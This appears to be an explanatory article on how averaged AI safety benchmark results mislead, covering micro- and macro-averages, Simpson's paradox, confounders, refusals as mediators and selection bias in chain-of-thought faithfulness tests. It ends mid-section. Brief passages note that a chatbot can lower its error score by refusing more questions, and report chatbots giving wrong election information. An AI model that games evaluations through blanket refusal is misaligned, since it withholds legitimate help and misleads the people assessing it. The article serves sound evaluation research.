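# How Aggregated AI Safety Test Results Mislead Decision Makers and the Public

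## What an AI safety score averages over

AI safety testing means giving an AI system questions or tasks and checking its responses for behaviour that somebody wants to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon or stating the wrong date for an election. Developers test their own models, and governments, universities and campaign groups also run tests. Much of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone can use a benchmark to compare two systems, or one system before and after a change, on the same questions.

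A single round of testing can produce thousands of outcomes, which publishers usually reduce to one percentage, rank or grade. Two especially common percentages are the violation rate and the attack success rate. The violation rate is the share of tested responses that break a stated safety standard. The attack success rate comes from tests in which people try to make a system misbehave. It is the share of attempts that succeed or of harmful goals that are achieved, depending on the report. Both rates come from a series of averages, each of which combines results from different groups, tasks or settings. Statisticians call this pooling. A pooled figure can be accurate without describing any of the groups it combines.

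### A test of seven chatbots

For example, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to ask seven AI products common voter questions about 63 close House, Senate and governor's races in the November 2026 US midterm elections. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR reported the findings nationally in November, in "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers".

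Hardly anyone asks seven chatbots the same question, so the 14% average doesn't measure any particular voter's risk. A voter who relied on Claude faced more than twice that rate. Gardner's announcement doesn't include the number of answers per product, but if all seven gave the same number, the four products without a published rate must have averaged about 7%.

The percentage also depends on which answers it covers. The 13.9% covers only answers about how to vote. Across all questions, including those on candidates' backgrounds, their policies and the likely winner, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. Among the answers about how to vote, 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. A journalist could accurately report any of these four figures in a headline.

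Even the order of the products changes with the failure one chooses to count. In October a polling firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been inventing data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) traced the invented polls through the 151,872 answers that the project had collected since July, and found them in 869. That is 0.6% of the total. But the polls turned up in only 15 of the 63 races, and if every race drew the same number of answers, the rate in those 15 was about 2.4%. ChatGPT repeated the false figures 258 times and Claude 147 times, the reverse of their order on voting logistics. (These are counts, so the comparison holds only if the two products gave similar numbers of answers.)

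### From one response to the published figure

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot gives the right deadline for registering to vote in Nevada. Turning that question into a published percentage takes several decisions, and changing any one of them can change the result even if the chatbot stays the same.

The tester first has to word the prompt. Dewey Digital took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept their exact phrasing, so its test is close to what people type. Many benchmarks are further from real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIR 2024, a benchmark covering the risks named in government regulations and company policies, consists mostly of prompts that a language model wrote and people then reviewed. Such prompts can cover rare dangers that a sample of ordinary questions would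 miss, but the failure rate on them is weak evidence of how often users will encounter a failure.

A safety score also averages over the model's settings, including its version, its standing instructions, whether it can search the web, and the interface used to reach it. A chatbot's website and the interface its maker sells to software developers can give different answers even when they run the same model. The organisers of a 2024 election test acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that they had queried five models through developer interfaces, which do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots. Companies also add election features to their products. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would work with Democracy Works to display voting and registration details when people in the US ask about them. A test that bypasses the public product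 may miss such features.

The same question arose over the 2026 results. NPR reported that Anthropic, Claude's developer, objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface. If so, the choice of interface does not explain much of Claude's error rate. Readers still need to know which interface was tested, because a figure for "Claude" could refer to the model alone or to the product that voters open. Yu and colleagues recommend that testers record the interface, the date of access, the standing instructions and the settings for every run. They found that even AIR 2024, which they rate highly in other respects, does not fully record whether its tests used a developer interface or a public one.

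In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the settings are part of elicitation, which is everything testers do to draw a behaviour out of a model, including prompts, tools and the number of attempts. Some testers also build a scaffold, which is software around the model that splits up tasks, calls tools or passes messages between copies of the model. A model that rarely fails in plain conversation may fail more often inside a scaffold, and readers can't tell from the final percentage alone which of the two the testers used.

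A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester must also decide how many times to ask and how to combine the answers. If the chatbot gets the Nevada deadline wrong in two of ten attempts, its average failure rate on that prompt is 20%. The rate is 100% if the tester counts the prompt as failed after any wrong answer, and 0% if the tester counts it as failed only when most answers are wrong.

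Then a judge, which may be a person, a written rule or another model, decides whether each response counts as a failure. Judges make mistakes, but the score also depends on how failure is defined, and the definition can matter more than everything else. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study of four chatbots in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. The first figure is two and a half times the second because it counts more kinds of failure. The 2024 election test, reported in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, also used a voting rule. It counted a response as inaccurate if a majority of the testers judged it so, and about half of the responses were. If one tester's judgment had been enough, the share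 would have been the same or higher.

Testers must also decide whether to count unanswered questions as failures, as successes or not at all. In the 2026 test, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Suppose a chatbot declines 32 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the other 68 wrong. Its error rate is 10% of questions asked, 15% of questions answered, or 42% if unanswered questions count as failures. A chatbot can improve its score on the first measure by declining more questions.

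*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, describes one way to prevent models from scoring well by refusing everything. The benchmark NESSiE pairs each test of withholding forbidden information with a test of providing authorised information. A model passes only if it does both, so one that always refuses scores zero.

The tester now begins to average across different questions, combining the Nevada prompt with the other voting prompts. Each prompt usually gets the same weight, although people may ask one a thousand times as often as another. The voting prompts may form a stratum, one of the groups into which testers divide results before comparing them. Other strata might be medical advice, cyberattacks or answers in Spanish. The mix is the share of all test cases in each stratum. The person who assembled the benchmark chose it, either deliberately or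 by collecting whatever was easy to collect. Finally, a publisher may use a weighting rule to merge several benchmarks or hazards into one number, called a composite score. Solanke found composites weighted equally, by subject area and by difficulty, as well as composites that depend on whether the system cheated.

Readers can seldom tell from the name of the final figure which of these choices were made. Solanke found "attack success rate" used for raw counts of successful attacks, for counts that merge attacks using the same strategy, and for scores graded by severity. "Safety score" meant strict non-disclosure of a secret in one benchmark and a weighted measure of medical safety in another. Solanke did not count how many of the 195 benchmarks have this problem, so the catalogue shows that the labels are unreliable, but not how often a given comparison is wrong.

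### Micro-averages and macro-averages

When a tester pools several categories there are two standard ways to do it. A micro-average counts every response equally: add up all the failures and divide by all the responses. A macro-average counts every category equally: work out the failure rate in each category, then take the mean of those rates. In symbols, if category *h* has *f<sub>h</sub>* failures in *n<sub>h</sub>* responses and there are *H* categories,

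micro-average = (*f*<sub>1</sub> + … + *f<sub>H</sub>*) / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + … + *n<sub>H</sub>*)

macro-average = (*f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub> + … + *f<sub>H</sub>*/*n<sub>H</sub>*) / *H*

Suppose a model fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts for hazard A (1%) and 20 of 100 prompts for hazard B (20%). The micro-average, which pools all the responses, is 30 failures in 1,100, or 2.7%. The macro-average, which weights the two hazards equally, is 10.5%. A developer could truthfully publish either number for the same model behaviour.

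The gap arises because hazard A supplies 91% of the responses and so receives 91% of the weight in the micro-average. With equal numbers of prompts in each category the two averages would coincide. Each also has its own weakness, which appears when somebody changes the benchmark and leaves the model alone:

| Benchmark | Hazard A | Hazard B | Micro-average | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 of 1,000 | 20 of 100 | 2.7% | 10.5% |
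| 1,000 more prompts for A, same failure rate | 20 of 2,000 | 20 of 100 | 1.9% | 10.5% |
| A split into two categories | 5 of 500 and 5 of 500 | 20 of 100 | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Adding prompts to an easy category lowers the micro-average, and splitting an easy category into several lowers the macro-average. The macro-average therefore depends on how the test divides hazards into categories.

Whether the micro-average or the macro-average is right depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a reported figure is meant to estimate. The micro-average estimates the chance of failure for a response drawn at random from this collection of prompts, while the macro-average estimates it for a response drawn at random from a hazard that was itself chosen at random. Neither is the failure rate users will experience, unless the benchmark's mix of hazards happens to match the mix in their requests. If 99% of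 real requests resembled hazard A and 1% resembled hazard B, users would see failures about 1.2% of the time. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of request is in practice, and found that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in the risk their use implies.

### How much detail benchmarks keep

Yu and colleagues reviewed which risks 210 safety benchmarks were designed to detect, how they scored responses, and how they linked those scores to real-world harm. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only measure was a rate based on a binary outcome, such as pass/fail or harmful/harmless. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and in 14 of those the levels had a principled basis. The 2024 testers received advice from Meta's Llama 2 to vote by text message, which no US state allows. A pass/fail rule counts that advice and a wrong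 closing time for a polling station as one failure each.

Two-way scoring is cheap, and judges can check one another's decisions more easily than they can agree on a five-point scale. However, the 79% figure shows that most of the benchmarks discard severity before any averaging starts, and no later breakdown can restore it. The figure does not measure how many benchmarks withhold separate rates for each hazard and language, since two-way scoring still allows them to be published.

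The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a systematic review of 445 benchmarks by 42 researchers, which found that only 16% of the studies examined used statistical methods when comparing models. Leaving these methods out matters most when tests are small. If one model fails on 10 of 100 prompts and another fails on 14 of a different 100, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in the second model's favour to 13 points in the first's, so ranking the two would mean very little. The review also covered tests of general ability, so the 16% figure is not specific to safety benchmarks.

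### Who acts on the figures

As the Oxford Internet Institute notes, the EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". That phrase does not by itself specify whether a developer should report a micro-average, a macro-average or a separate rate for each hazard.

Journalists have less space. Bloomberg Government's report on the Forum AI study gave both the 90% and the 36% figures, so readers could see that most of the failures involved something other than a factual error. A report with room for only one of these figures would have left a very different impression, whichever one it included.

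Developers use test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, and sometimes to fix a product already on sale. According to NPR's report on the voting test, Microsoft said it has improved Copilot's election answers. The 14% is no use for that kind of fix, because an engineer needs to know which questions Copilot got wrong and through which interface. Buyers seldom publish why they chose one system over another, so it is hard to document how much a safety score influences a purchase. Solanke argues that people who choose among benchmarks rarely read the technical appendices and rely on reputation, the names of the measures and the headline numbers. A buyer who reads scores the same way could assume that two "safety scores" measure the same thing.

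## Simpson's paradox and how a combined result can reverse

One system can fail less often than another in every stratum of a safety test and still have the higher pooled failure rate, even when failures are counted the same way for both. This can happen when the first system faced more of the hard cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, or a Simpson's reversal.

Simpson's paradox is named after Edward Simpson, a British statistician who published a short paper on it in 1951, though Karl Pearson had described effects of this kind in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces Simpson's example of a medical treatment and 52 patients. Treated patients recovered at a higher rate than untreated patients among both men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7) and women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5). When men and women are combined, half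 of the treated patients recovered (20 of 40) and so did half of the untreated (6 of 12), so the treatment looks useless.

In Simpson's example, the difference disappears in the pooled figure without reversing. The encyclopedia's definition of Simpson's paradox includes this case. So does the formal definition in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which allows ties in the pooled figure or in the strata, but not in both. In a strict reversal, which allows no ties, system A fails less often than system B in every stratum but more often overall.

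### An invented example with two models

Suppose a developer uses two kinds of harmful request to test whether a new model is safer than the old one. Plain requests ask for forbidden help directly, and disguised requests hide the same thing inside a story or a code. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Plain requests | Disguised requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 18 of 900 fail (2%) | 20 of 100 fail (20%) | 38 of 1,000 fail (3.8%) |
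| New model | 4 of 400 fail (1%) | 90 of 600 fail (15%) | 94 of 1,000 fail (9.4%) |

The new model is safer on both kinds of request, but its overall violation rate is 9.4%, about two and a half times the old model's 3.8%. Someone who saw only those two figures would probably conclude that the update had made the product more dangerous. Both figures are correct, but the new model's is higher because testers gave it six times as many disguised requests, which are at least ten times as likely to cause a failure as plain ones.

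### The pooled rate as a weighted average

A pooled failure rate is the sum, over all strata, of the failure rate in the stratum multiplied by the share of cases in that stratum. If system *X* has failure rate *r<sub>X,s</sub>* in stratum *s*, and *w<sub>X,s</sub>* is the share of its cases that fall there, then

*R<sub>X</sub>* = Σ<sub>s</sub> *w<sub>X,s</sub>* × *r<sub>X,s</sub>*

where Σ<sub>s</sub> means adding up over the strata. For the two models:

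old model: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

new model: 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 15% = 9.4%

The gap of 5.6 points therefore combines a change in the model with a change in the test. A little algebra separates them:

*R*<sub>new</sub> − *R*<sub>old</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> *w*<sub>new,s</sub> (*r*<sub>new,s</sub> − *r*<sub>old,s</sub>) + Σ<sub>s</sub> (*w*<sub>new,s</sub> − *w*<sub>old,s</sub>) *r*<sub>old,s</sub>

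The sum containing the difference in rates is −3.4 points, the effect of better behaviour, and the sum containing the difference in shares is +9 points, the effect of a harder test. (The split isn't unique. Using the old model's shares for the behaviour part and the new model's rates for the test part gives −1.4 and +7, which also add to 5.6.) If the shares were equal, the second sum would be zero, so a reversal can happen only if the two systems have different shares.

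For the combined result to reverse, the shares must differ and the new model's worst failure rate must also be higher than the old model's best. This is because a pooled rate always lies between the lowest and highest of the stratum rates that go into it. In the example, the new model's worst rate is 15%, on disguised requests, well above the old model's best rate of 2%, on plain requests.

A smaller change in the mix would also have erased the apparent improvement. Disguised requests made up 10% of the old model's test. Raising their share to 20% in the new model's test is enough to erase the whole improvement, and above 20% the new model's pooled rate exceeds 3.8%.

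A difference in mix can also make an update look better than it is. If the testers had swapped the two tests, the old model would have failed on 12.8% of requests and the new one on 2.4%. The update would then seem to have cut failures by 10.4 points, although it cut them by only 1 point on plain requests and 5 points on disguised ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Good and Mittal (1987), calls it an "amalgamation paradox" when a pooled effect is larger or smaller than the effect in every subgroup. This error may be harder to catch than a reversal, since the update did reduce failures and the developer has little reason to question good news.

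Even a model that has not changed can appear to get worse. The old model scores 3.8% on its own test and would score 12.8% on the new model's test, although it behaves identically on each kind of request. Yule's 1903 paper dealt with this case, in which the pooled figures show a difference that is absent within every group.

### Why one fixed test cannot produce a reversal

Suppose systems A and B face the same mix, so that both have the share *w<sub>s</sub>* of their cases in stratum *s*. Then

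*R<sub>A</sub>* − *R<sub>B</sub>* = Σ<sub>s</sub> *w<sub>s</sub>* (*r<sub>A,s</sub>* − *r<sub>B,s</sub>*)

If A fails less often in every stratum, every bracket is negative. The shares are positive, so the sum is negative too, and A has the lower pooled failure rate.

A strict reversal therefore can't occur when testers score every model on all items of one fixed benchmark and give each item the same weight for every model. This holds for any grouping of the items, such as by hazard, language or difficulty, because every model has the same share of items in each group. It also holds if testers ask each question ten times, as long as they do so for every model.

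A macro-average also can't reverse an order that holds in every category, because its category weights are fixed. In the invented example, the macro-average is 11% for the old model and 8% for the new one, the same order as in each category. But if the mix of easy and hard prompts within a category differs between the models, the result for that category can still reverse, and this can reverse the macro-average too.

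The proof concerns the direction of a difference in rates, so it offers less protection when researchers report odds ratios, which compare the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) and are common in medical statistics. The encyclopedia cites a 1987 example by Greenland in which the odds ratio is the same in every group but halves when the groups are pooled, even though the mix is equal.

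### How test mixes come to differ

When models learn to pass a benchmark's prompts, its makers add harder ones, so a new model's score and an old model's published score can be based on different mixes of easy and hard prompts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar pattern in baseball. Batters have been striking out more often over the years, even though they have become better at hitting difficult pitches and no worse at hitting easier ones. The rise could be due to pitchers throwing a larger proportion of difficult pitches.

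Laboratories also collect different prompts. One might have a large team working on cyberattacks and another on medical advice, and each would report an "overall" rate dominated by its own speciality. Even two laboratories using the same benchmark can end up with different mixes of prompts if one runs only part of it to save money.

Some testers deliberately target a system's known weaknesses. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it makes the number of hard cases depend on the system. If a team discovers that a model gives in to requests written as poems, it will probably write more poems, and the model's attack success rate will rise as it does so. Similarly, doctors give more of a drug to patients who respond poorly to it, so higher doses can be associated with weaker effects in the records.

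Discarding responses can reverse a comparison even when both models are tested on the same benchmark. Suppose the old and new models in the invented example each face 500 plain and 500 disguised requests. With every response counted, the old model fails on 11% and the new one on 8%. Now suppose a software fault makes the testers discard 400 of the old model's 500 disguised responses as invalid, and it still fails on 20% of those that remain. Its overall rate falls to 30 failures in 600, or 5%, which is lower than the new model's 8% only because most of its responses to disguised requests were not scored.

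Refusals can have the same effect. In the 2026 voting test, chatbots left 32% of Spanish questions and 14% of English ones unanswered. If a tester dropped those cases from a test with equal numbers of questions in each language, Spanish would make up 44% of the remaining answers instead of 50%. Chatbots that decline Spanish questions at different rates would end up with different mixes of Spanish and English answers.

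Testers sometimes restrict the scored cases on purpose. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents through the skills they use, reports one attack success rate over all evaluated cases and another over only those in which the agent also completed its original task. The restricted rate is useful because it measures how often attacks succeed when the agent still does the work that the user asked for. But each combination of agent software and model completes a different set of tasks, so the restricted rates have different denominators and possibly different mixes of cases. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had the highest restricted rate when it ran the model GLM-5.1, which could be partly because of which tasks GLM-5.1 completed. The rate over all cases doesn't have this problem, so it's helpful that the benchmark provides both.

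### Kidney stones

In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) examined which kidney stone treatment was the most successful and cost-effective. They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone, or smaller than 2 millimetres, after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients, and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes stones through a small puncture, succeeded in 83%. The puncture operation was also cheaper, at an estimated £1,861 against £3,500.

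*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) divides the same patients by the size of their stones:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Puncture operation | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had the higher success rate for both small and large stones but the lower rate overall, because 75% of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with 23% of puncture operation patients. This strict reversal has the same structure as the invented example, with open surgery in place of the new model.

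These counts illustrate the reversal, but they don't establish which treatment works better. The 95% confidence interval for open surgery's advantage runs from just below zero to 13 percentage points for small stones, and from about −7 to +16 points for large ones. The pooled difference of nearly 5 points in favor of the other treatment could also be due to chance. Likewise, an apparent reversal in a small AI test, with 80 cases in a stratum, may be noise.

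### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes for autumn 1973. In a 1975 paper in *Science*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the 12,763 applications. They found a statistically significant difference between the sexes in only ten of 85 departments, of which four admitted fewer women than expected and six admitted fewer men.

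The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page based on a statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, gives the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% of 108 | 62% of 825 |
| B | 68% of 25 | 63% of 560 |
| C | 34% of 593 | 37% of 325 |
| D | 35% of 375 | 33% of 417 |
| E | 24% of 393 | 28% of 191 |
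| F | 7% of 341 | 6% of 373 |
| All six | 30% of 1,835 | 45% of 2,691 |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which accepted most of their applicants. The other women applied to departments that rejected most applicants, which pulled down the women's overall admission rate. Standardisation recalculates the rates as if both sexes had applied to the same mix of departments. On the University of Pennsylvania page, the standardised rates are 39% for men and 43% for women.

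Berkeley is probably the most famous example of Simpson's paradox, but these six departments don't form a strict reversal, because men did slightly better in C and E. Combining A and B into one group and the other four into another does produce one. In the first group, about 80% of women were admitted against 62% of men, and in the second, 26.5% against 25.5%. So whether results count as a strict reversal can depend on how finely they are divided.

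Readers can also easily misread a breakdown of the gap. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) uses a method from game theory to divide the 14.17-point gap among the six departments. It assigns 6.77 points to department A and 5.96 to department B, the two departments where women had their largest advantage. Those departments contribute most to the gap because so many men applied to them and got in. An official who investigated the largest contributors for bias against women would start with the wrong departments. A safety team could make the same mistake by assuming that the model deteriorated on the hazard that contributed most to a worse score.

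The department figures don't show whether women were treated fairly, because they don't explain why women applied where they did. Whether to trust the department figures or the combined figure depends on the question and on why men and women applied to different departments.

### How often reversals occur

Complete reversals are rare in randomly generated data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman from 2009, in which at most about 3% of tables showed one. That figure is a weak guide to AI testing, because testers don't assign cases at random. If they routinely give newer models harder tests, they create the link between the model and the mix of test cases that a reversal requires.

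Analysts can also find more reversals by dividing the results in more ways. A safety test that records hazard, language, prompt length and interface offers many possible divisions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Some of these reversals are duplicates. If every Spanish prompt in a test came from one contractor, a reversal by language would appear again as a reversal by contractor. Yang and colleagues found that between 20% and 48% of the reversals in their real datasets were redundant in this or similar ways.

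Dividing the data once does not prove that the comparison is sound, either. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) proves that the direction of a comparison can flip again with each added factor, no matter how many are added. In principle, the new model could be worse overall, better once testers separate plain requests from disguised ones, and worse again once they also separate the results by language. I would be surprised to see a long chain of such flips in practice.

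### Cancellation, changing weights and the ecological fallacy

People often use "Simpson's paradox" for any average that conceals something, including cancellation, in which effects of opposite sign add up to little or nothing. If an update lowers a chatbot's failure rate by 4 points in English and raises it by 4 points in Spanish, a test with equal numbers of prompts in each language will show no change. This can happen even when both versions are tested on a fixed benchmark with the same mix of prompts. In Simpson's paradox, the effect has the same direction in every subgroup but the opposite direction in the total.

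Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, separate the two causes, which they call imbalance and heterogeneous effects, but use "Simpson's paradox" for both. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) also uses the term for a drop in fairness that appeared only in ambiguous contexts and did not show in the average. The distinction matters in practice because giving both systems the same mix removes a reversal, but cancellation remains until someone publishes the separate results.

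Rankings can also change when someone changes the weights. Suppose that, on the same test, model P fails on 2% of plain requests and 20% of disguised ones, while model Q fails on 5% and 11%. P has the better overall score if disguised requests make up less than a quarter of the test, and Q does if they make up more. This isn't a Simpson's reversal, because neither model is better on both kinds of request, so the ranking depends on how much each kind matters.

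Such changes are common in tests of general ability. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared open-weight models on English-language tests across subjects and found that the median model's best and worst ranks were five places apart. Pairs of models with nearly equal overall scores (a median gap of 1.24 percentage points) typically differed by 4.70 points when compared subject by subject.

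Some benchmarks are more sensitive to their weights than others. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) studied 19 benchmarks and five families of models, and removed items from subject areas that had too many. Overall scores shifted substantially on benchmarks where performance had been uneven across areas and stayed fairly stable on the others. None of these three studies was specifically about safety, so they show how easily ability rankings change but only suggest that safety rankings may too.

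The ecological fallacy is the separate mistake of inferring something about individuals from figures that describe whole groups. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more foreign-born residents tended to have lower illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), but foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12). The two results differed because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

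In AI testing, this risk arises when comparisons use one number per product. Suppose that, across ten chatbots, those that search the web more often make fewer errors about elections. This doesn't show that searching makes an answer more accurate, because the companies that turned on web search may have better models. Within each chatbot, the answers that relied on a search could even be less accurate than the others. A tester can't rule this out from ten overall error rates, and would need to record, for each answer, whether the chatbot searched and whether the answer was right.

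## When results should be combined and when separated

A pooled figure can suggest the wrong conclusion, but breaking the results down and trusting the separate figures is right only for some tests. Whether it is right depends on why each case ended up in its stratum, which nobody can tell from the figures alone.

### The same table with opposite answers

Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, a report that the *Annals of Statistics* published in 1981, showed this with one set of numbers. In their example, 40 of 80 patients receive a treatment:

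| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 recover (60%) | 7 of 10 recover (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 recover (20%) | 9 of 30 recover (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 recover (50%) | 16 of 40 recover (40%) |

This is another Simpson's reversal. The doctors gave the treatment mostly to men, who recover more often with or without it. A new patient is therefore better off untreated, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's sex.

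Lindley and Novick then applied the same numbers to a different example. The treated and untreated groups became white and black varieties of a plant, recovery became a high yield, and men and women became tall and short plants. Here the pooled figure is the right one to use, and it favors planting the white variety. White plants do worse than black plants of the same height, but 30 of the 40 white plants grew tall, compared with 10 of the 40 black ones, and tall plants yield more.

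*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) traces the difference to cause and effect. Pearl relies on the theorem that if an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, and doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes, it also makes the outcome more likely overall. A treatment doesn't change patients' sex, so if it harms both men and women, it can't help patients overall. The theorem doesn't apply to the plants because variety affects height, so planting the white variety changes the proportion of tall plants.

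In an AI test, separate figures for each stratum are usually the fair way to compare two models if replacing one with the other wouldn't change which cases fall into each stratum. Otherwise, the separate figures may leave out part of what the new model does, or compare two different sets of cases.

Pearl's full rule uses causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. Splitting results by some factor gives the effect of X on Y if the factor is not a consequence of X and the split blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Checking whether the factor comes before X is a poor substitute for this rule. In one of Pearl's diagrams, the factor can come before X, and splitting by it still creates a bias. In another, the factor blocks only some of the misleading paths, so neither the pooled nor the separate figures are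 right.

Armistead (2014), in *Resurrecting the Third Variable*, objects that analysts can still learn something about how a study went wrong from a factor with no causal role, and that they should examine any reversal before accepting either the combined or the separate figures. This is a good reason to publish both sets, but it doesn't help someone decide which model is safer. That decision is hard to make without asking whether the factor has a causal role.

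### Confounders: when testers choose the cases

A confounder is a factor that affects both sides of a comparison: which group a case belongs to and how the case turns out. In the invented example of plain and disguised requests, the kind of request is a confounder. The diagram has three arrows:

- kind of request → which model receives it
- kind of request → failure
- model → failure

The testers chose the requests beforehand and sent most of the disguised ones to the new model. Neither model influenced that choice, so the fair comparison is between their results on each kind of request. A publisher who needs a single figure can standardise the results by giving each kind of request the same weight for both models.

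The same structure often appears in medical data. In an example from Teng and Lin, a COVID-19 vaccine was 91.8% effective against severe illness in people under 50 and 85.2% effective in people over 50. A report that 60% of patients in hospital with COVID-19 had been vaccinated might still suggest that the vaccine didn't work, because it combines the age groups, and older people were more likely both to get vaccinated and to become severely ill.

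If testers switch to disguised requests when they see them working, the model's answers influence the mix of requests, so the kind of request is no longer purely a confounder. The pooled rate then estimates how often this team succeeds when it can choose its method, which may be exactly what a developer wants to know. The separate rates show how well the model resists each method.

### Mediators: when a new model refuses more

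A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect, such as height in the plant example. In AI safety tests, the most common mediator is probably refusal. A new model may refuse more requests, and a refused request can't produce a harmful answer, so one path runs from the model to refusal to harm. Another runs directly from the model to harm, because the answers it does give may also be different.

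Suppose that testers send the same 1,000 harmful requests to an old model and a new one:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 500 | 100 |
| Harmful answers | 100 | 40 |
| Harm per answer | 20% | 40% |
| Harm per request | 10% | 4% |

Harm per answer has doubled, while harm per request has fallen by more than half. If the question is how much harm these requests lead to, harm per request is the right measure, because it includes the new model's refusals, which harm per answer leaves out.

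The rise in harm per answer doesn't show that any answer got worse. Suppose the new model refuses 400 of the requests that the old one answered and gives identical answers to the other 100. If 60 of the old model's 100 harmful answers were to the refused requests, both models give the same 40 harmful answers to the 100 requests they both answered. The new model's rate per answer is higher only because it eliminated 340 harmless answers along with the 60 harmful ones.

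Harm per answer is still useful for judging how far to trust the answers a model does give. Neither measure shows how much refusals hurt people with legitimate requests, because all 1,000 requests in this test are harmful.

A developer that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon sometimes has to ignore refusals, because attackers may get past them. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its capability tests count refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. The commentary also argues that this adjustment probably explains the few large jumps in Astra's scores. A reader could therefore mistake a rise in refusals for greater skill.

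Testers faced a similar choice with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of the tasks in its index and included the older model's answers in the score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The combined score is closer to what a customer gets, but it measures both models together.

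### Selection: when testers keep only some outputs

Selection bias arises when testers choose which outputs to keep using a rule related to the behaviour they want to measure. It can create a pattern that doesn't exist in the full set. The best-known form is Berkson's paradox, which Joseph Berkson described in 1946 using hospital patients. Two unrelated diseases can look connected among people in hospital, because a patient who doesn't have one of them must be there for some other reason.

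In Pearl's example, someone tosses two fair coins many times and writes down only the results with at least one tail. In these records, the first coin is always tails when the second is heads, but only half the time when the second is tails. The coins seem to influence each other only because the double heads are missing. In a diagram, each coin has an arrow into "written down", and statisticians call a common effect like this a collider.

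The same problem can affect tests of a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of trouble. This is more useful if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. Some researchers test faithfulness only on questions the model got right. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured how much this restriction changes the result.

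Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems with several linked steps, then the same problems with one intermediate value changed. A program calculated the correct answer to both versions. Pan and Pan counted a model as faithful on a problem if it answered the changed version correctly. Because the program could score every problem, they could compare faithfulness on all the problems with faithfulness on only those whose original version the model had solved.

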